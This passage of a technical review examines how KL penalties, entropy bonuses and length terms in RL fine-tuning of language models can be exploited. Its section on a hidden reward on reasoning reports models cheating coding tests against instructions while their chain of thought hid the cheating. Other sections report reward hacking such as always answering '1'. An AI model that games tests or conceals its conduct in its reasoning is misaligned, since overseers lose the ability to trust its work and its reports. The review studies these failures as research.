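Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to keep the KL constraint but change the reference policy to a "pessimistic" imitator, taken from earlier work by Cohen. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives "reply" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.4, and another gives each 0.5, the imitator gives "reply" 0.5 and "wait" 0.4. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks a person for help.

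If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than that person would. For any policy π, it follows that

KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖person)

If the threshold for dropping models is low enough, the set of remaining models includes the true model with high probability. When it does, any policy within the KL budget is at least as close to the person as to the imitator. If the person would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it.

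This guarantee has practical drawbacks. The imitator is impossible to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no workable approximation to test. A system built this way would sometimes stop and ask for help, though less often over time. It would also be less able to do things that no human would do. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replies that people can often judge an outcome, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have thought of the steps that led to it.

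Another commenter there suggests applying a KL penalty to high-level summaries as well as to tokens, so that text must look normal at every scale. This addresses a concern raised in a different LessWrong thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, where a commenter suspects that the penalty mainly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. But summarising two sets of texts in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them, so a penalty on summaries would add restraint only through a larger coefficient, or through a separate reference model that is better at recognising abnormal summaries than abnormal tokens.

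### Majority votes and the answer span

A policy can also change the end of a response in a way that adds little to the KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) studied RL on mathematics problems without an answer key. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem and receives a reward for each one whose final answer matches the most common answer. It can earn this reward by reasoning better or by giving the same answer every time.

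Ye and colleagues argue in a lemma that the KL penalty favours changing only the answer over changing the reasoning. GRPO sums a K3 penalty over tokens, and K3 is never negative, so every token that departs from the reference policy adds to the total. Changing the answer alone therefore incurs a penalty at only a few tokens, rather than the many involved in changing the reasoning. The vote depends only on the answer, so both changes can earn the same reward. In a companion lemma, they state that if a policy reaches agreement by distorting a fixed share of its reasoning tokens, the penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

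The argument is informal and incomplete. It counts the tokens that change, but the KL penalty also depends on how much their probabilities change. As in the silent teacher case, a few early tokens can redirect everything that follows with little further penalty. The lemma is most convincing when the reasoning clearly supports one answer and the policy gives another, because then the change is limited to the answer.

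Ye and colleagues found this behaviour when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting. The model ended up answering "1" to practically every problem, although only about 2.4% of the correct answers were 1. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. In one example, the model correctly worked out that the sum of two numbers was −5/3, then gave 1 as its final answer.

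During training, KL divergence rose sharply on answer tokens but much more slowly on reasoning tokens. The overall KL stayed low even as accuracy approached zero. By contrast, a method that rewarded the model's confidence in its own text collapsed into repetition with a spike in KL. A developer watching only the overall KL would have noticed the collapse into repetition but not the loss of accuracy in the first case.

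With β = 0.005, the penalty was too weak to offset the reward for even an absurd answer. Suppose the reference policy gave "1" a probability of one in a million after the correct derivation, and the trained policy almost always produced it. K3 for that token would be about 12.8 and the penalty 0.064, while the reward for agreeing with the majority would be 1 (before GRPO rescales the rewards).

Ye and colleagues address this by leaving the answer tokens out of the update. The vote still determines the reward, but the reward changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and formatting tokens. They also replace the all-or-nothing vote with a score for how common each answer is, and have the model compare pairs of solutions to produce extra votes. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the full method averaged 35.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 32.6% for the best checkpoint of majority voting and 35.6%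 for training with the correct answers. Without the masking, the average fell to 34.2% and the collapse returned.

Training was also stable when answer tokens were only partly masked and kept a quarter of the usual reward gradient, but keeping half led to gradual decline and three quarters to rapid collapse. Using a larger model reduced the problem but didn't solve it. With majority voting, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to 79.8% on a validation set and then fell to 75.1%, while the masked version finished at 80.3%.

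The mask also removes the KL penalty from the answer tokens, yet their KL divergence stayed low. The collapse was therefore caused mainly by the reward's direct effect on those tokens, not by a lack of restraint on them. The reported comparisons don't vary β, so they don't measure how much the KL penalty itself contributed to the concentration.

### A hidden reward on reasoning

A KL penalty on every token also affects the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers can check this reasoning for signs of misconduct, but only if it reflects what the model then does. *Preliminary investigation* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether a KL penalty makes a model's reasoning less consistent with its actions.

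Golechha and colleagues trained open-weight models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them honestly. The training environment had known weaknesses that allowed a model to pass the tests without solving the problem. The researchers described these weaknesses in the instructions and asked the models not to use them, but all the models learned to use them anyway. The researchers then measured how often a model's reasoning didn't match its final code, for example when the reasoning described an honest attempt but the code exploited a weakness.

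When the experiment was repeated on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with three random seeds, the mismatch was consistently more common with a KL penalty than without one. With Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained with only one seed, it rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it. The coefficient was only 0.02, and the penalty made up 2–3% of the total loss.

Golechha and colleagues think the penalty acts as an unstated reward for ordinary-looking reasoning. If a model can cheat without first reasoning about it, honest-sounding reasoning and an open admission lead to the same test score. The task reward then gives the model no reason to prefer either, so even a small pull towards the reference policy can decide what it writes. The penalty's share of the total loss says little about its influence on those tokens. (Golechha and colleagues cite Vassoyan and colleagues as evidence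 that a share of 1% can be enough to constrain exploration.)

Golechha and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the penalty only to the final output, not the reasoning. This roughly halved the mismatch, to about 50%. The KL divergence on reasoning tokens was also much lower in runs where reasoning and code didn't match, as expected if the penalty was pulling the reasoning back towards its original style. But the remaining mismatch must have another cause, as Qwen's 70% rate without any penalty also suggests. They suggest that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions may have given it a habit of describing honest work.

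Another fix was to subtract 0.5 points from the reward when an AI judge found a mismatch between the model's reasoning and its code, whereas passing the tests by cheating earned 4. The reasoning then became almost fully consistent with the code. Golechha and colleagues are unsure whether training against such a judge is wise, since a model might learn to satisfy it in an unintended way. They also found a possible trade-off, because models whose reasoning was open about cheating showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour on other tests as models whose reasoning concealed it.

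Golechha and colleagues' explanation builds on *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), which separates rewards for the output from rewards for the reasoning text. The two are "in conflict" if reasoning text that scores well can't describe the computation needed for a good output. In its experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, while other rewards did not. Golechha and colleagues add that a KL penalty can create such a conflict even when developers never meant to reward the reasoning. They argue that a company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning should disclose any KL penalty on it.

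They are uncertain how far this applies to real training runs. Their environment had only a few weaknesses, and the same ones worked on every problem, so they were easy to exploit without reasoning. Leading models may also be more open in their reasoning to begin with. The biggest unknown is whether leading laboratories use a KL penalty at all. Golechha and colleagues say that most open recipes include one, including those from DeepSeek and Kimi, although Lambert lists Kimi K3 among the models trained without one.

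### Response length and total KL

Although the KL penalty adds up over tokens, it doesn't favour short answers at the exact optimum. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so two responses with equal reward keep the same relative probability they had under the reference policy, whatever their lengths. A long answer incurs no extra penalty if its later tokens follow the reference policy.

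A real policy seldom returns to the reference policy so neatly. The same weights produce every token, so training that changes the model's style usually changes it throughout the response. If the average log-ratio is 0.02 nats per token, 300 additional tokens add 6 nats, which at β = 0.1 subtracts 0.6 from the return. Stopping early then increases the return, unless the extra text adds at least that much reward. But stopping early also adds to the penalty. If the reference policy would end the response at a given point with probability 0.05, always ending there adds 3.0 nats, the same as 150 tokens at 0.02 nats each.

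Reward models often favour longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and Goyal, 2023) found that much of the reward improvement from RLHF came from longer responses, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's benefits over supervised fine-tuning. It traced this mainly to reward models that had learned to favour length. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), responses from PPO without a KL penalty grew close to the maximum length, while PPO with a penalty produced shorter ones. The penalty may have limited length directly, or indirectly by reducing how much the policy exploited the reward model.

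Short responses aren't necessarily caused by the KL penalty. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model's reward was the log-probability it gave to a reference answer. On tasks without checkable answers, its reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens and never recovered. The paper doesn't fully explain this, but suggests that shorter reasoning happened to score better early in training.

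Dividing the KL penalty by the response length removes the cost of steady drift but creates a different incentive. A policy can dilute a one-off switch by writing more, much as some students in on-policy distillation diluted an unfavourable average. The same figure per token can also describe very different policies:

| Policy | Length in tokens | KL per token | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady small drift | 250 | 0.004 | 1 nat |
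| One switch costing 10 nats | 2,500 | 0.004 | 10 nats |
| Steady small drift | 10,000 | 0.004 | 40 nats |

Total KL is more informative because it limits how much more common any behaviour can become. With a total KL of 1 nat, a policy can show a behaviour in every response only if the reference policy already shows it in at least 37% of responses. A cap of 0.004 nats per token is strict for short answers, but it allows a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens a total of 40 nats, a limit that excludes almost nothing the reference policy could plausibly write.

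But a large total KL divergence doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A harmless change of style over 10,000 tokens could add 40 nats, while the teacher that stopped speaking to its student needed no more than 20.

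## Can entropy bonuses and length terms be exploited in the same way?

Many developers use other regularisers alongside the KL penalty or instead of it. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for varying its choices, and a length term rewards or penalises the number of tokens in a response. A policy can exploit both even when the code is correct. An exact KL penalty can never raise the average return, but an exact entropy bonus is never negative, and random text maximises it.

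### What an entropy bonus rewards

The entropy of the policy at one position is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) · log π(a)

summed over every token a in the vocabulary. It is zero when the policy is certain of the next token. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size V, or 10.8 nats for 50,000 tokens. Entropy is closely related to KL divergence:

H(π) = log V − KL(π‖uniform)

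An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty whose reference policy picks tokens at random, plus a constant for every token.

Suppose the entropy coefficient is 0.01 and the code sums the entropy over the response. A thousand random tokens then add 108 to the objective, while a correct answer adds 1. A thousand tokens of fluent text, with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token, add 3. A correct answer adds about as much as nine random tokens, so the best 1,000-token response would be almost entirely random and would include the correct answer only if that took fewer than about nine tokens.

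Averaging the entropy over tokens limits the bonus to 0.108, however long the response, but this weakens the bonus relative to the task only if the code doesn't average the task term as well. The original GRPO does average it, dividing the task term by the response length. In a 1,000-token response, a reward of 1 then has the same effect on the update as a reward of 0.001 would without the division. The ratio of the bonus to the task reward is again 108 to 1, before GRPO rescales the rewards.

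The easiest way to raise entropy is to spread a little probability over many unsuitable tokens. A policy that splits its probability equally between two good words has an entropy of 0.69 nats. It gets the same entropy by putting 95.7% on one good word and spreading the other 4.3% evenly over 150,000 tokens. If it did this at every token, 89% of 50-token passages would contain at least one random token.

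Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, found that typically fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary had a probability above one in a million. They argue that an entropy bonus pushes hardest on the other tokens, because the factor 1 + log π(a) in its gradient is largest in magnitude for rare tokens. They acknowledge that this leaves out how a change in the model's weights affects the probabilities. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's logit is −π(a) · (log π(a) + H), which is tiny for any single rare token. The bonus can still do harm because all tokens share the model's weights, so one change can make thousands of rare tokens more likely at once.

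### Entropy out of control

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that none of five fixed entropy-bonus coefficients kept entropy steady in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus averaged over tokens. At a coefficient of 0.005, the bonus could never exceed 0.06, yet by step 40 the distribution for the first token was nearly uniform and the output was largely meaningless. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied the length limit while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle.

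| Experiment | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 0.0001 | Entropy fell towards zero |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 0.0005 to 0.01 | Entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.001 | No explosion |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.005 | Explosion by step 40 |
| Huang and colleagues, 32-token limit | 0.01 | Accuracy 30.0 points below PPO without a bonus |
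| Huang and colleagues, 512-token limit | 0.01 | Accuracy 64.1 points below PPO without a bonus |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.05 | Near-uniform distribution |

Without a bonus, the Countdown model solved 64.12% of the puzzles at the 512-token limit, so the bonus removed nearly all of its ability to solve them. Much smaller coefficients helped at 32 tokens but not at 512. On the MATH problems, every coefficient Huang and colleagues tried hurt performance once the limit reached 4,096 tokens.

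They explain the effect of length with a simple model. If each token has a probability ε of being invalid, and one invalid token ruins the answer, a response of T tokens is valid with probability (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001, this probability is 97% at 32 tokens, 60% at 512 and 1.7% at 4,096. A real model can recover from some invalid tokens, so the actual damage is smaller.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best possible reward includes a bias term from the entropy bonus, and this term grows with response length and vocabulary size. With one correct response of 1,000 tokens, a 50,000-token vocabulary and a bonus coefficient of 0.01, the term is 108, so the bound guarantees nothing when the reward is at most 1. In a synthetic test with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or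 15 actions were optimal, but not when fewer than five were.

An entropy bonus coefficient that works in one run may fail in another. In the Skywork experiments, a coefficient of 0.001 made entropy fall steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rise steadily on another. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the same difficulty with a search agent. Without a bonus, the agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. With a bonus, it either kept falling or rose until the output was noise, depending on the coefficient. Verma attributes this to using a fixed bonus against a pressure towards certainty that changes during training.

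Training may also not recover once the text becomes incoherent. If every response in a GRPO group fails, all the advantages are zero, and the entropy bonus alone determines the update.

These failures resemble bad behaviour under a correct KL penalty, since the code measures entropy accurately and the policy raises it in an unwanted way. But an entropy bonus directly rewards the bad behaviour, while under a KL penalty some other reward has to make it worthwhile.

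Entropy can rise without a bonus, so a rise doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting one. PPO-style algorithms limit how far one update can raise a token's probability, and Clip-Higher loosens that limit. In the Skywork experiments, loosening it from 0.20 to 0.28 made entropy rise sharply without any bonus. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a run on Qwen3-8B-Base in which entropy stayed high and volatile after step 100 while performance stalled. Whatever its source, the rise seems to contribute to the damage. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), suppressing updates on tokens predicted to raise entropy made training more stable, while suppressing updates on tokens predicted to lower it hastened collapse.

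A reward based on entropy can also fail by driving entropy too low. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a measure of token-level entropy as the reward. In the worst run, entropy fell to about 0.007, responses grew to about 8,174 tokens, and accuracy dropped from a peak of 15.8% to 8.3%. Repetitive text is very predictable, so a policy can have low entropy without knowing the answer.

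### Remedies for the entropy bonus

One approach is to compute entropy only over plausible tokens, which removes the reward for spreading probability over the rest of the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues use either the top two tokens or the smallest set with 99% of the probability, then scale the result to have the same maximum as entropy over the whole vocabulary. A policy can still get the full bonus, but only by spreading probability evenly over the plausible tokens.

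Jiang and colleagues also restrict the bonus to the positions where the policy is least certain, and penalise departures from the initial entropy instead of maximising entropy. On five mathematics benchmarks, this method averaged 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for an ordinary entropy bonus and 44.2% for no bonus. The ordinary bonus therefore helped little even when it didn't make entropy explode.

Another approach is to adjust the coefficient during training. Shen lowers it when entropy goes above a chosen range and raises it when entropy falls below. The Skywork team set a target of 0.2 nats, which prevented entropy from collapsing and improved test results. Entropy was still unstable with four updates per batch, and the team suspected that the bonus was raising the probability of unintended tokens across the vocabulary. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, also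 proposes an adaptive coefficient, and *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* describes a schedule that switches between raising and lowering entropy.

*Long-MDR* (2026) strengthens the entropy bonus only if entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped improving. The developers then return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training with a larger coefficient and a lower learning rate. Hu and colleagues instead generate half of the responses from the original prompt and half from the same prompt with a random "seed" number added. They reward variety in the original half and certainty in the seeded half, so that variety comes more from different lines of reasoning and less from random tokens. Their average gain over GRPO was 0.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

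Some runs may not need an entropy bonus. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites strong results both with and without one. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7B model scored 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark.

### When a length penalty makes answers too short

A length penalty is cheapest to satisfy by stopping immediately. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, write the usual form as

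total reward = R + λ · S

where R is the task reward, S is higher for shorter responses, and λ sets the strength. Because the two parts simply add, a policy can gain from S without improving R.

GRPO can make this much worse. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every answer in a group is wrong, R is the same for all of them and only length distinguishes them. The advantage is then

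λ · (S − average S) / (λ · standard deviation of S)

and λ cancels. With a penalty proportional to length, four wrong answers of 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens get advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether λ is 1 or 0.001. The update strongly favours the shortest wrong answer. The same cancellation happens when all answers are correct, though there a preference for shorter answers may be what the developer wants.

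Li and colleagues compared several length terms after 800 training steps. AIME24 consists of hard competition problems, while MATH500 is easier.

| Training | AIME24 score | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length term | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Penalty on longer correct answers, λ = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
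| Multiplicative length term | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The length penalty on correct answers lowered the MATH500 score by 26.7 points. Under this rule, a wrong answer gains no reward and even a long correct one keeps a reward of at least 0.8, so the policy was not increasing its return by getting answers wrong. A more likely cause is that most groups on easy problems contain only correct answers, so length alone determines their advantages. In that case, a sound reward produced a wrong gradient, as in some of the KL failures.

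Li and colleagues also tried a penalty modelled on the one for Kimi k1.5, which gives shorter wrong answers a higher reward than longer ones. Training collapsed, which they attribute to adding the penalty to the reward. If they are right, the policy was exploiting the regulariser. Their own method multiplies the reward R by a factor that shrinks with length, so a wrong answer with R = 0 gains no reward for being short. With negative rewards, this method would favour longer responses, because the smaller factor would bring their reward closer to zero. In a group of correct answers, rewards differ only by length, as with the additive form, so the multiplicative form can't by itself explain the better MATH500 result. Li and colleagues also calibrate the strength of their length term.

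### When the task reward is at fault

Answers can also become too short even when training includes no length penalty. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct to answer questions about images. Its accuracy reward rose during training, but its responses became shorter and often incomplete because the task reward didn't sufficiently penalise missing detail. Gulhane and Indurthi added a penalty for wrong answers shorter than the shortest correct answer in the group, which stabilised response length. A policy could avoid this penalty by padding its wrong answers, though the paper doesn't report this.

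*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports the opposite problem in a model that names the emotions in a video. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra emotion words did not lower the score and increased the chance of matching the correct answer. The model learned to exploit the task reward by listing many emotion words. The remedy was a length penalty, tested in three versions. If the correct answer has four words and the model gives eight, these versions multiply the reward by 0.20, 0.50 or 0.67.

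*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes a run that rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only for the length of its summaries, with the highest reward at exactly 20 characters. The model instead began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. All responses then had nearly the same length and reward, so the advantages fell to zero and the update could only reduce the KL penalty. These responses scored badly under the reward function, so the policy was stuck rather than exploiting anything, although the post calls this reward hacking.

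None of these cases involves a policy padding its answers to collect an explicit length bonus. The closest evidence comes from Singhal and colleagues, who documented that reward models tend to favour longer answers.

### How dividing by length favours long failures

An algorithm can favour long responses without any length term. The original GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in that response. Suppose two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and each has an advantage of −1 because other answers in the group were correct. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so the update discourages the long answer a tenth as strongly per token.

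This affects the decision to stop. Suppose the two answers are identical for 99 tokens, and the policy then stops or continues with probability 0.5 each. The sample that stopped pushes the stop token's logit by −0.01 × 0.5 = −0.005, and the sample that continued pushes it by −0.001 × (−0.5) = +0.0005. The total is −0.0045, so the policy learns to continue, although both choices led to the same failure. With equal weights per token, the two pushes would cancel.

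For correct answers the effect reverses, because tokens in shorter answers get a larger positive weight. The policy therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. Like K1 in the loss, this is a gradient error, because the return is no higher for longer wrong answers.

In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues (not the group that compared KL estimators) proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO. According to Jiang and colleagues, it removes both the division by length and the division of advantages by their standard deviation. The first change gives every token in the example the same weight. The second also helps with explicit length penalties, because λ no longer cancels when all answers in a group are wrong.

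Jiang and colleagues built their method on Dr. GRPO because its developers reported higher accuracy and shorter responses than with GRPO. A later comparison by Hu and colleagues was less favourable. Dr. GRPO's released model, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 42.3% across five mathematics benchmarks, while Hu and colleagues' own GRPO run averaged 45.0%. The Dr. GRPO model scored higher on AIME24 (29.2% against 21.3%). The two models came from different training pipelines, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing length normalisation.

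### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Even a length penalty that works as intended can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, subtracting λ points from the reward per 100 tokens. They tested λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. The penalty shortened the responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended TriviaQA questions correctly. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

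Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", where removing one bias from the reward redirects optimisation towards another. It can happen even when the correction is exact. Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 tokens and one point for a confident tone, although neither length nor confidence makes an answer better. The policy can produce a confident 100-token answer or a cautious 300-token one, and the reference policy assigns each a probability of 0.5.

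| Reward | Confident, 100 tokens | Cautious, 300 tokens | Optimal probability of the confident answer at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Length bias removed | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |

The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the length bias no longer offsets it. This problem appears only in what the trained policy writes. A test of the reward model would show that the correction had removed the length bias and changed nothing else.

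The experiment's results also fit a simpler explanation. At λ = 4, a 25-token caveat adds a full point to the length penalty, so the policy may have dropped its caveats to shorten its responses, whether or not the reward model favoured confidence. In that case, the length penalty itself would have rewarded overconfidence.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another or overcorrecting it, even with access to the true reward, but measuring several features of the trained policy's own responses can. The researchers surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another or lowering the true reward.

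## How does this fit Goodhart's law?

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower point that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Over-optimisation of a reward model fits this definition well. Exploitation of the KL penalty fits only in part, because some failures come from faulty code rather than from a measure that used to work.

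### The four variants

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, the options that score highest tend to have a positive error as well as a high goal value. Suppose goal and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An option that scores 4 is still a good choice, but its expected goal value is only 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

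*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer track the damage the wind causes.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure of learning, but the students have not learned any more. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of causal Goodhart "metric manipulation".

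*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another agent with its own goals. In the story behind the "cobra effect", British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

### Two proxies in one objective

The RLHF objective contains two proxies. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and closeness to the reference policy is a proxy for staying where the reward model is reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) describes the purpose of the KL penalty in the same way.

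A standard inequality shows how well closeness can do this job. Let X be the reward model's error, meaning its score minus the true value of a response. For any t > 0,

E_π[X] ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(tX)]) / t

If X is normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives

E_π[X] ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

A small KL divergence therefore limits the average error only loosely. With 10 nats, the policy's average error can be as high as 4.5 standard deviations. The inequality is also useful only if E_ref[exp(tX)] is finite for some t > 0, so it doesn't help when the errors have heavy tails.

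### Where each failure belongs

| Failure | Measure, and what it stands for | Nearest variant | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model overrates unusual text | Score, for human preference | Regressional and extremal | Good |
| Rare bad behaviour becomes constant for a few nats | Closeness, for reliable scores | Extremal | Good |
| Random tokens under an entropy bonus | Entropy, for useful variety | Extremal | Good |
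| Every answer becomes "1" under majority voting | Agreement, for correctness | Causal | Good |
| KL penalty makes reasoning look ordinary | Reasoning text, for the model's conduct | Causal | Fair |
| False bonus | KL estimate, for KL divergence | Causal | Poor |
| Wrong gradient | KL estimate, for KL divergence | None | None |

The teacher that stopped speaking to its student is an example of extremal Goodhart. Low KL divergence goes with sensible replies in ordinary conversations, but that relationship need not hold when the messages are empty. The failure of majority voting is an example of causal Goodhart. Agreement and correctness at first had a common cause, the model's ability to solve the problem, but training then raised agreement directly, without necessarily improving that ability.

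A policy that collects a false bonus is like the teacher who alters grades, since only the number improves. The case of the blocked EOS token is closer to the cobra story, which Manheim and Garrabrant model as an agent changing a factor that was constant when the rule was designed. Here that factor is the EOS probability. It is the same in the trained and reference policies at the start of training, so the faulty estimate is exactly right at first and becomes wrong only as the trained policy moves.

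The faulty code measured a quantity that happened to match the KL divergence at the starting point, so there was no regularity for optimisation to destroy. Correcting the code removes the bonus completely, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no inexact measure can escape the regressional effect. A false bonus also doesn't require an adversary, since a policy can drift into one through ordinary updates, whereas the cobra breeders knew about the payments.

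A wrong gradient is not a Goodhart effect, because training never optimises the measure. With K1 in the loss, the logged KL stays accurate under exact sampling, but the update does not follow the gradient of the KL.

### How true reward rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, contains the classic measurements of over-optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

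As the KL divergence grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL, simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β_n · d)

RL: R = d · (α − β_r · log d)

The constant α, which differs between the two methods, sets the early gain. β_n and β_r set how quickly the decline arrives and are unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β_r − 1), and the gold score returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β_r), where the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The gold score declined more slowly with larger proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), then tested it successfully with 60,000 (about 10 nats).

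They also compared their results with the four variants. Independent, normally distributed noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but could never make it fall. They therefore attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moved away from the text the reward model was trained on. They expected no adversarial effects, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. That assumption was reasonable for GPT-3-era models, but may not hold for today's.

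In Gao and colleagues' runs, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so the extra proxy score was all error and the gap between the two scores widened. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. A penalty can raise the proxy score at a given divergence because the optimum of the penalised objective has the highest proxy score available for its KL divergence.

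"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result. Some changes to a policy also increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward score, so closeness to the initial policy is a weaker indicator that the proxy score is reliable.

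### Later results

The RL curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve predicted win rates with half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

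The KL divergence at which over-optimisation starts can vary between models, even within one family. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes with an entropy term in place of the KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at KL values that did not cause an immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models. A KL budget that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for a larger or smaller one.

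Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide the most direct update in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, which examines how the budget should depend on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe this relationship cleanly. The 2026 study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts.

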